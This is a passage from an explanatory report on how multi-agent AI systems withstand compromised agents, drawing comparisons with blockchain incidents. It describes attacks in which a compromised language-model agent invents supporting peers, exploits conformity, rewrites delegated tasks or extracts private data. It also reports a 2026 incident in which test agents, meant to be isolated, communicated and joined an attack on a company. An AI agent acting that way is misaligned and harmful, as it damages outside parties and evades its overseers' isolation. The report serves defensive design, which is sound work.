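This was partly because the honest agents had no reliable way to count their opponents. In the four-agent debate, the attacker invented two agents, so each honest agent saw three wrong answers. It also had three right ones, including its own, if the honest agents were all correct. Opponents therefore appeared to make up 50% of the group, when the real share was 25%. If the attacker in the six-agent test invented agents in the same proportion, which would be three, the apparent share was still 44%, although the real share had fallen to 17%.

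The rest of the explanation is conformity, the tendency to adopt an opinion because others hold it. Cui and Du draw on earlier studies that found language models conform more when more of their peers agree, when the discussion lasts longer and when they are unsure of their own answers. The attacker exploits this tendency with a false message that claims wide support and complete confidence. Three wrong answers against three right ones would only tie, so Cui and Du attribute the attack's persistence to the claims that make the wrong answers believable.

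Their other results fit this account. Accuracy under attack was lower after four rounds than after three, so further discussion spread the error instead of correcting it. Agents running reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to rely on their own first answers and resisted attacks better than agents running conventional models.

However, conformity accounts for only part of the loss. The compromised agent ran DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the two models in the debate. Without an attack, four agents that all ran the weaker model got only about 60% of the maths problems right, compared with 93% for the mixed group. Compromising the DeepSeek-R1 agent therefore deprived the group of its best source of correct answers as well as misleading the other agents. In a separate test where all the agents ran the same model, the attack reduced accuracy on logical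 fallacies from 94% to 78%, a much smaller drop.

Both effects are reasons to doubt that the percentage of compromised agents is an adequate measure of the threat. That percentage counts all agents equally, but an attacker will prefer to compromise the agent that the others have most reason to believe.

### A model of stubborn agents

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology to analyse how one agent can take over a group's opinion. The model describes people who are influenced by those around them but remain partly attached to their initial opinions. Earlier researchers had set up language-model agents to imitate it. The 2026 paper reports that groups of language-model agents follow it closely without being set up to, and that this holds for several families of models.

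In its standard form, the model gives every agent *i* an opinion *x*ᵢ, which changes in each round as follows:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*)

The number *s*ᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. An agent with a stubbornness of 1 always keeps its first opinion, *x*ᵢ(0), while an agent with a stubbornness of 0 adopts an average of the current opinions. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the trust that agent *i* places in agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

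Suppose the ten payment agents discuss a forged invoice, and each holds an opinion from 0 (certain it is forged) to 1 (certain it is genuine). Nine agents are honest and start at 0.2. The tenth is compromised and always says 1. Each honest agent gives all ten opinions equal weight, including its own, and has a stubbornness of 0.1.

The average opinion at the start is 0.28. After one round, each honest agent is at 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.27. The compromised agent's opinion has not changed, so it pulls them again in the next round. After eight rounds the honest agents pass 0.5, and they eventually settle at 0.58. All nine now think the invoice is more likely genuine than forged, although no new evidence has appeared.

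The final opinion depends heavily on how stubborn the honest agents are:

| Stubbornness of honest agents | Final opinion with one of ten compromised | Final opinion with three of ten compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

One compromised agent does more harm among easily led agents than three do among stubborn ones. If the honest agents have no stubbornness, a single compromised agent eventually wins them all over. Adding more honest agents only delays this, so such a group can't safely tolerate any compromised agents.

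The layout of the network also matters. Suppose the honest agents have a stubbornness of 0.2 and give half of their total weight to a coordinator, which is the only compromised agent. They then settle at 0.73, which is worse than the 0.64 they reach with three ordinary compromised agents, even though the coordinator is only 10% of the group.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* derives conditions under which a group is secure and proposes defences that take the network's layout into account. The equation also shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of agents adjusting their trust. In the first example, with a stubbornness of 0.1, if the honest agents notice that one member never changes its mind and cut its weight from 10% to 2%, they settle at 0.32 instead of 0.58, and the attack fails.

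But an honest agent may also have good reason not to move. Suppose the forged invoice has fooled nine agents, which start at 0.8. The tenth has looked up the supplier and found that it doesn't exist, so it stays at 0. With equal weights, it brings the others down to 0.42, and they refuse the payment. If they cut its weight to 2% because it seems stubborn, they settle at 0.68 and pay. A rule based only on how much agents move can't distinguish an attacker from the one agent that has checked, because the arithmetic is the same for both.

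An attacker who knew about such a rule could also avoid looking stubborn by starting close to the honest agents' opinion and moving away gradually, like the robots that kept their false reports within the filter's limits. A defence that works against a completely rigid attacker may therefore work less well against one that adapts.

### Chains of delegation

Aggregation and debate both give several agents the same question. In some other systems, each agent does part of a job, decides what remains and passes it to another agent of its choice. Nobody plans the whole job in advance or sees all of it, and no other agent repeats a step to check it. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) studied how much harm one compromised agent can do in such a chain. They used two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

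Some of the attacks try to make the answer wrong. The compromised agent can report a false result, falsify the record of earlier work or rewrite the task so that every later agent solves the wrong problem. The most effective of these attacks made every task fail. Other attacks leave the answer correct but waste resources, for example by passing work back and forth or always choosing the least capable agent. These increased the amount of text the models had to process by up to 7.7 times and the running time by up to 3.2 times. In a third kind of attack, the compromised agent extracts private information by asking other agents about their past work. In the worst case, it obtained 94% of the relevant earlier tasks.

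The earlier calculation for a chain of five agents assumed that compromised agents are spread at random, so a smaller compromised share means fewer compromised chains. That assumption fails if the attacker can influence where the work goes. In one of the attacks, the compromised agent edits the task to name itself as coordinator and tells the others to send everything back to it. Even if only one agent in a hundred is compromised, that agent can take part in most of the remaining steps once a task reaches it.

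A compromised agent can also try to avoid suspicion by instructing an honest agent to return the false answer to the user. Someone who checked only which agent sent the answer would blame the wrong one.

As a defence, Laws and colleagues designed a signed record of the whole chain. The user signs the original task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then signs a message stating what it did and what it is passing on. The message includes a hash of the previous message, a short code that would change if anyone altered that message. Agents cannot rewrite an honest agent's signed entry without leaving evidence.

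If the user suspects a problem, an auditor examines the record. A program first checks the signatures, the hashes and the deadline. A language model then reads a summary of each step and names the agent it considers responsible. This second check is necessary because an agent can sign its messages correctly and still lie about the work. The auditor detected and correctly attributed 98% of the attacks, and the signed record added almost no delay.

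That is a strong result for finding a culprit, but it does not show that the system would work with 30% of its agents compromised. The auditor is told that an attack has occurred and that at most one agent is hostile. If 30% of agents were compromised and a task passed through five different agents chosen at random, two or more of them would be compromised 47% of the time. Laws and colleagues also assume that compromised agents don't collude, but an attacker who controlled several would have good reason to coordinate them.

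Telling the auditor that an attack has occurred may also lead it to accuse an honest agent that only made a mistake. The 98% detection rate for attacks doesn't measure how often this would happen. Some evidence is ambiguous even when no language model is involved. If an agent rejects a message as badly formed, the auditor cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, so it has to suspect both.

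An audit would also happen after the first $40,000 had gone, though the company could then remove the compromised agent before it handled another invoice. To prevent the first loss, the company would have to check the record before instructing the bank, and that check would have to catch attacks nobody yet suspected.

### Defences against persuasion

One defense against these attacks is to collect every agent's answer before any agent reads another's, as SecMAS does. In the opinion model's terms, the honest agents are then completely stubborn. The agents can still discuss their answers afterwards, as long as the system keeps the first answers and requires an explanation if the majority verdict changes.

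However, an agent that never changes its answer cannot benefit from better-informed agents. In Cui and Du's maths test, the mixed group did much better than a group that ran only the weaker model, probably because weaker agents adopted the stronger agent's answers. Attackers exploit this same willingness to follow others, so a designer cannot remove the vulnerability without losing some of the benefit. Making agents more independent is worthwhile if they are about equally capable and can each do the task alone, but less so if only a few of them know the answer.

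Designers can also limit the influence of each agent. Cui and Du's attack worked because the honest agents mistook invented messages for real ones. Ordinary code can attach the sender's identity to every message and accept one answer from each agent, so a message that imitates three agents counts only once. Cui and Du consider conventional defences against Sybil attacks largely ineffective here, since those defences look for false members and this attack creates none. They suggest searching the logs for compromised agents and then ignoring them. Counting answers in code would address the problem earlier, but only if the count decides the result. If honest agents still read the message, it may persuade them to change their own votes.

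Limiting the number of rounds also reduces attackers' influence. Suppose the honest payment agents have no stubbornness and start at 0.2. They pass 0.5 in the fifth round if one of the ten agents is compromised, and in the second if three are. A short discussion therefore gives some protection against a single attacker but very little when 30% of agents are compromised.

The remaining defense is to check the answer against evidence from outside the group. A program can compare the account number on an invoice with the one in the company's supplier register, digit by digit, and no argument from an agent will affect the result. This would catch a false answer that is almost identical to the correct one, which a similarity rule might miss. It would also help the lone honest agent that had found the supplier to be fictitious, because its claim could be verified rather than weighed against nine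 opinions.

The evidence has to reach the check by a route the attacker does not control. In Cui and Du's attack, the malicious instructions arrived in outside material that an agent looked up, so telling agents to search for more evidence could expose more of them to the attack. A lookup in a fixed register is safer than a web search because it returns a value for a program to compare, not text for a language model to interpret. The company must then protect the register as carefully as the agents, because an attacker who can change the account number there doesn't need to compromise any agents.

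## What deployed systems show

Public blockchains provide the longest open record of systems designed to work as long as the hostile share stays below an assumed limit. In a blockchain, separately owned computers maintain a shared ledger, adding one block of transactions at a time. Strangers can join, outsiders can watch most of the activity, and attackers have plenty to gain. Companies rarely publish comparable records of their internal systems.

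### Ethereum's one-third limit

On the Ethereum blockchain, the agents are validators, which propose blocks and vote on them. Each validator's owner must first deposit a stake, typically 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. Votes are weighted by stake, so the adversarial fraction is a share of the money deposited. A block becomes final, meaning the network will not normally reverse it, once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it.

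*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page on the project's website, lists what an attacker could do with different shares of the stake:

| Attacker's share of stake | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| 33% | Stop blocks from becoming final |
| 34% | Also make two contradictory versions of the blockchain final |
| 51% | Also exclude chosen transactions and control which new blocks are added |
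| 66% | Also rewrite blocks that were already final |

The 34% figure follows from the overlap between quorums. The attacker votes for both versions and arranges for each to reach half of the honest validators. Each version then has 34% plus 33%, or 67%, which is just over two thirds. To split the honest validators this way, the attacker must also have some control over when messages arrive.

If fewer than two thirds vote, Ethereum keeps adding blocks but stops making them final. A seller can still accept a small payment at once but wait for finality before handing over a car. PBFT, by contrast, stops processing requests when it lacks a quorum.

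Blocks that are not yet final are less protected. In each 12-second slot, one validator proposes a block and a committee votes. Suppose an attacker with 30 of every 100 committee votes is due to propose. It builds a block and votes for it but keeps both the block and the votes hidden, so the 70 honest voters see an empty slot. When an honest validator publishes the next block, the attacker releases both. Honest validators follow the version with more votes, so they abandon the honest block.

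Researchers later found variants of the attack that needed only 2% of the stake, and then one that needed only a single validator. Ethereum's developers responded by giving each block that arrives on time a temporary bonus worth 40 votes, which outweighs the attacker's 30. An attacker with more than a third of each committee would still win.

An attacker can also turn the penalties described below against honest validators. Zhang, Li and Duan showed in *Max Attestation Matters* that an attacker with 29.6% of the stake could repeatedly make honest validators lose money. The one-third limit protects finalized blocks, but it does not guarantee that honest validators will find it worthwhile to stay.

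### Penalties for contradictory votes

Signed messages can prove that an agent contradicted itself, though sometimes too late to prevent a bad decision. Ethereum uses such proof to punish the agent afterwards, a process called slashing. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator with 32 ETH that signs two blocks for the same slot, or two conflicting votes, immediately loses about 0.008 ETH. The network also begins removing it, which takes 36 days.

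A potentially much larger penalty follows on day 18. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, from Benjamin Edgington's online book about Ethereum, gives the formula as

penalty = min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

where *B* is the validator's stake, *S* is the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and *T* is the total stake of all active validators. Ignoring rounding, each slashed validator loses 30% of its stake if validators with 10% of the total are slashed together, and 60% if the figure is 20%. At one third, it loses everything. Making two contradictory versions final requires at least that share of the stake to cast conflicting votes, so the attacker would lose its whole deposit.

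The formula also gives operators a reason to run different programs on their validators, because an operator whose validators all share one faulty program risks a larger penalty than one whose validators fail separately.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, proved that slashing can make an attack costly for any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake, provided the network is synchronous. Financial penalties can therefore deter attackers who are already strong enough to break the agreement. This deterrent has hardly been tested. According to eth2book.info, every slashing but one appears to have come from an operator running the same validator on two computers at once, perhaps in a misguided attempt to keep it online.

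Slashing would be less useful to a company whose agents approve payments. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials has deposited nothing, so any fine would fall on the agent's owner. Slashing also applies only to agents that contradict themselves. A compromised agent that tells everyone to pay a forged invoice has not done so, and its signature proves only that it voted to pay.

Ethereum also penalizes validators that fail to vote. If the network goes more than four epochs, or about 26 minutes, without finalizing blocks, it begins to reduce the stakes of validators that are not voting. This inactivity leak continues until the absent validators hold less than a third of the remaining stake and the others can finalize blocks again.

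The leak can strengthen an attacker who keeps voting. Suppose an attacker holds 30 of 100 units of stake, online honest validators hold 20, and disconnected honest validators hold 50. Finality can resume once the leak has cut the disconnected validators' stake to 25 units. The total is then 75 units, and the attacker holds 40% of it. Castro and Liskov's warning about excluding slow but honest servers applies here too.

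### The Prysm fault of December 2025

Validators can run any of several client programs, written by different teams. On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running one client, Prysm, became overloaded. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the fault to votes that referred to an out-of-date block. To check such a vote, Prysm recalculated an earlier state of the whole network. Some computers attempted more than 700 of these recalculations at once and could no longer respond to their validators in time.

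At the lowest point, only 75% of Ethereum's stake was voting, and finalizing blocks requires 66.7%. If validators holding one-ninth of that voting stake had also failed, Ethereum would have stopped finalizing blocks. Cointelegraph, a news site, put Prysm's share of validators at 22.71%, which roughly matches the fall in voting.

| Time on 4 December (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:45 | Prysm computers begin to fail |
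| 03:30 | The Prysm team receives reports that voting has fallen to about 75% |
| 04:34 | The team publishes a workaround |
| 04:45 | Voting passes 80% |
| 06:00 | Voting passes 90% |
| 07:12 | Voting passes 95% |

The validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards, and 248 of the 1,344 blocks due during the incident never appeared. Recovery was quick partly because the fix was already installed. Operators only had to restart Prysm with a different setting, according to *Post Fusaka issues summary*, a preliminary report on the incident.

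In May 2023, out-of-date votes overloaded Prysm and other Ethereum clients. Voting participation fell to 40% one day and 30.7% the next. Blocks stopped becoming final for four epochs the first time and for nine epochs, about an hour, the second. The network recovered both times without intervention, partly because another client, Lighthouse, ignored the out-of-date votes and kept working.

Testing did not reveal the fault either time. The version of Prysm that failed in 2025 had run on test networks for a month without trouble. The fault appeared only when a large network had many validators out of sync with the rest. Offchain Labs had already concluded in 2023 that test networks did not represent the real one.

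The diversity rule, under which no more than *f* agents may share a component, explains the different outcomes. In 2025, the faulty client had less than a third of the stake, so the others could reach a quorum without it. But the incident increased the network's dependence on another client, Lighthouse, which Offchain Labs reported a week later might run more than 56% of the network. A similar fault in Lighthouse would stop blocks from becoming final. If its share passed two thirds, a different kind of fault could make the network finalize an invalid block.

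The 25% that stopped voting were silent rather than hostile. Silence is the easiest kind of failure to tolerate, and every operator wanted to repair the problem. The incident is good evidence that Ethereum can lose a quarter of its voting power and still finalize blocks, but it does not show how the network would perform if that quarter sent conflicting votes.

### The disputed majority on Monero

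Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, relies on miners rather than validators with deposits. Miners are computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. When there are two versions of the blockchain, the network follows the one that took more work to produce. A miner with more than half of the computing power can therefore eventually replace any recent block.

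In August 2025, the rival blockchain project Qubic announced that it had "reached 51% of Monero's hashrate dominance", as quoted in The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic's Role*. Hashrate means computing power. The claim was hard to check because Monero hides who receives the reward for each block.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks by looking for patterns in them, monitoring the instructions Qubic sent its miners, and using data from Monero users who were watching Qubic's network. They also used keys that Qubic disclosed after each week to see which rewards it had received. Of the 13,000 blocks they first attributed to Qubic, 12,989 also appeared in the users' data.

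The final count attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4%) to Qubic. Its share approached or exceeded 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe examined the 24 hours around the announcement and found that the rewards for 250 of 699 blocks, or 36%, went to Qubic's wallet. He thought it implausible that Qubic had a majority. The Qubic community paid for his analysis, but he had long criticized the project, his conclusion went against its claim, and he published the data and a program for checking them.

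### How a minority can rewrite blocks

Qubic did considerable damage without a lasting majority of mining power by using selfish mining. A selfish miner that finds a block keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while other miners waste effort extending the old chain. If the secret chain becomes longer than the public one, the miner can release it and make the network discard the other miners' blocks.

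If both versions are the same length, the result depends on which one other miners choose to extend. Lee and Kim found that they almost never extended Qubic's version, probably because its blocks reached them later. In that case, the standard formula for a selfish miner's share of accepted blocks simplifies to

*R* = (4α²(1 − α)² − α³) / (1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)),

where α is its share of computing power.

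| Share of computing power | Share of accepted blocks |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 19.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 48.4% |
| 45% | 65.2% |

Under these conditions, selfish mining pays only for a miner with more than one third of the computing power, and a miner with just over 40% gets most of the blocks. A designer who assumes the system is safe up to 50% overlooks attackers who hide blocks.

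Qubic usually had too little computing power to profit from withholding blocks. In ten periods when it appeared to be withholding them, it had about 28.3% of the computing power but received 25.8% of the accepted blocks. Slower block production later made the puzzles easier, which let Qubic recover some of the loss. Across those periods and the gaps after them, it still earned 4% less than it would have from honest mining.

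The attack continued anyway, which weakens the argument that attackers will stop when another agent costs more than it can earn. Lee and Kim suggest that the publicity may have had value for Qubic besides the mining rewards. If so, an estimate based only on what an attacker could take would have left out part of the motive.

The most serious disruption came on 14 September 2025. Qubic released a hidden version of the blockchain that replaced 18 blocks and cancelled 117 transactions, according to ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* (2025). This would seem almost impossible at Qubic's average share of the computing power. By a rough formula that Deshe uses, a miner with a 28% share has about a 0.3% chance of replacing six blocks and a one in 24 million chance of replacing 18. With a 45% share, the chance of replacing 18 rises to about 3%. Qubic's share was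 therefore probably much higher than average at the time, although the formula is too simple to prove it.

An average can hide short peaks in the share of compromised agents. A system might average 23% over three months but reach 50% during one afternoon, and an attacker who can choose when to act will attack then. Monero is especially exposed to such swings because miners can move ordinary computers from one project to another. A company that registers its own agents has more control over how quickly the compromised share can rise.

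### Five of Ronin's nine keys

Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022, players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a service called a bridge, which released funds when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. An attacker with four validators' keys (44%) could not withdraw anything without a fifth signature.

In March 2022, thieves obtained five keys and took 173,600 ETH and $25.5 million in a digital currency, worth more than $600 million in total. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, later explained how. The company ran four of the nine validators itself. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organization of players and investors, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. That arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. After breaking into Sky Mavis's systems, the thieves could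 use the company's four keys and obtain the fifth signature through the old permission.

The thieves needed signatures from five of the nine validators (56%), but they had to compromise only one organization, because Sky Mavis could produce all five signatures by itself.

The bridge's rule worked as designed, since it required five valid signatures and received them. The mistake was treating nine keys as nine separate obstacles. Inspecting the validators' software might not have revealed the problem, because the permission came from a business arrangement that had already ended. The company in the payment example would need to review everyone who can sign for each agent whenever an emergency or temporary signing arrangement ends.

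Sky Mavis responded by raising the requirement from five of nine signatures to eight. A thief with the same five keys would then have needed three more. But two unavailable validators can now block every withdrawal, whereas under the old rule it took five. Separating the keys would have reduced the risk of theft without making withdrawals easier to block.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. Checking the bridge's balance against its obligations every hour would have exposed the theft much sooner, however many keys the thieves held. Such a check would help limit a gradual theft, though it could not recover money already taken.

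### AI agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

That share is well above one third and above one half. If the 1,200 agents had been voting, the 700 could have blocked every decision under a two-thirds rule or approved anything under a simple majority rule.

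The 58% figure is not an estimate of how many agents an attacker could compromise in a working system, because the agents were under test and no outsider had taken them over. It also does not show that a design meant to tolerate 30% compromised agents failed, because nobody had designed this group to tolerate hostile members.

The incident is more useful as evidence about whether agents act independently. The agents were supposed to be isolated but were in contact, so one agent's behaviour could influence many others. The share that joined is therefore not a reliable measure of each agent's individual tendency to misbehave. Treating the 1,200 agents as independent would be the same mistake as treating Ronin's nine keys as independent.

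Incidents like these become public because they do visible harm or because outsiders can watch the system. Anyone can see how many validators vote on Ethereum, so Prysm's failure would have been hard to hide. Outsiders can't see the votes of ten private payment agents. If attackers controlled three of them and were outvoted, the result would look like ordinary disagreement, and the company might never investigate. Near misses are therefore probably underreported, and a list of disasters cannot show how often systems withstood compromised agents.

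The Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, say in joint guidance that information about threats to AI agents is still developing, and that industry reports emphasize misuse of AI platforms over threats specific to agents. The tests of language-model agents described earlier do not supply the missing information, because the experimenters chose what share of agents to compromise, while somebody running a working system would have to discover that share.

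### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a single compromised agent can cause failures throughout a system, and most of their advice is about limiting what that agent can do. They do not specify what fraction of compromised agents a system should tolerate.

One of their examples closely resembles the payment system. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those rights only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust this agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's genuine identity.

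The recommended remedies would make each step harder:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and the system refuses any agent missing from a central register.
- An agent has only the rights it needs for its task, and the system checks them at every request.
- Credentials for sensitive actions expire when the job is finished.
- Agents with risky tasks run in separate environments and cannot alter the logs.
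- No agent can increase its own rights.

Expiring permissions would have addressed the arrangement that exposed Ronin's fifth key. Separate identities alone would not have been enough, because the validator with that key already had its own identity.

The guidance also recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and requires both agreement among agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions. The designers or operators must decide which actions need a person's approval, because a compromised agent could otherwise classify its own action as harmless.

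The guidance doesn't specify how many agents should approve an action, or whether they may share a model. Two copies of one model would satisfy the wording but might make the same mistake. The guidance also advises organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its instructions for approving high-stakes ones. It is best read as a cautious starting point rather than a specification for a system that must keep working with 30% of its agents compromised.

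*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also focuses on what each agent can reach. It highlights three capabilities that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An email agent with all three could read a malicious message, search the inbox for secrets and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of these capabilities blocks this attack.

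Memory needs similar limits. According to the brief, malicious instructions can remain in an agent's memory, influence later tasks and spread to other agents. If ten agents share a memory, one corrupted entry may affect all ten, so the share of compromised agents could rise from 10% to 100% without another break-in. Giving each agent its own memory, and deleting what it no longer needs after each task, would confine most such corruption to one agent, but agents could no longer easily learn from one another's work.

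### When containment can replace voting

Containment limits the damage that a compromised agent can do, whereas voting tries to stop compromised agents from determining the result. The payment company could use containment by dividing the work among three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Reads outside documents | Sees company records | Can instruct the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | No | No |
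| Checker | No | Yes | No |
| Payer | No | No | Yes, but only to pay registered suppliers |

The reader extracts the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. An ordinary program accepts only those three fields and passes them to the checker, so instructions hidden in the invoice cannot easily reach the checker. The checker compares the fields with the purchase orders. The bank enforces the list of registered suppliers, so a compromised payer cannot add a new account.

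This arrangement does not depend on an honest majority, because even an attacker who controlled all three agents could not send money to an unregistered account. If the bank also refuses to release more than $20,000 a day without a person's approval, the attacker can move at most $20,000 for each day before somebody notices. The Ronin theft took six days to notice, and in that time an attacker could move at most $120,000 under this limit.

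That limit holds only if the controls are outside the agents. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed restrictions on tools and actions that an agent cannot override. A written instruction never to pay new suppliers is weaker, because a language model may ignore it after reading a malicious document. The person who maintains the supplier list also becomes an attractive target.

Containment can replace voting when ordinary code can check an action, when the company can reverse it, or when the largest possible loss is affordable. For example, an agent that drafts replies to suppliers but cannot send them does not need nine other agents to approve each draft. Containment is also often cheaper, because several models don't have to repeat the same work.

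It does not make the agents' answers correct. In the arrangement shown in the table, one compromised reader could misreport every invoice and stop all payments. If the supplier list and purchase orders were in order, it might also get the company to pay for goods that never arrived. The agents also work in a chain, the structure that lost the most performance in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

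Voting is still useful for such judgments. Ten readers could examine each invoice separately, and a program could count how many returned the same three fields. The readers have no access to the bank or the company's records, so an attacker who deceived all ten could produce a false result but could not send money to an unregistered account. If only three were compromised, the count could also prevent the false result, as long as enough honest readers read the invoice correctly.

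The controls themselves may need replicas. If a single program enforces the supplier list and it fails or is compromised, all the agents that rely on it lose their protection. Because the program follows fixed rules, ten separately administered servers could run it under a protocol such as PBFT and tolerate three compromised servers. The classical 30% assumption fits this small part of the system much better than the language-model agents.

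### Adding a person's approval

A human reviewer adds a further check on serious actions only if they can notice what the agents missed. In the earlier voting example, a group of ten agents with three compromised and a quorum of seven reached a wrong decision 3.3% of the time. A reviewer who independently misses one wrong decision in ten would reduce that rate to 0.33%, but one who sees only the agents' summary and always accepts it would leave it unchanged.

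The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may approve requests without reading them, and that people cannot practically review every output when many agents work in parallel. Asking for approval of every payment could therefore weaken the control. The company would do better to reserve approval for unusual or expensive actions and show the reviewer the original invoice, the supplier's record and the proof of delivery, all obtained without going through the agents. For a change to a supplier's bank account, the reviewer could telephone the supplier on a number already in the register.
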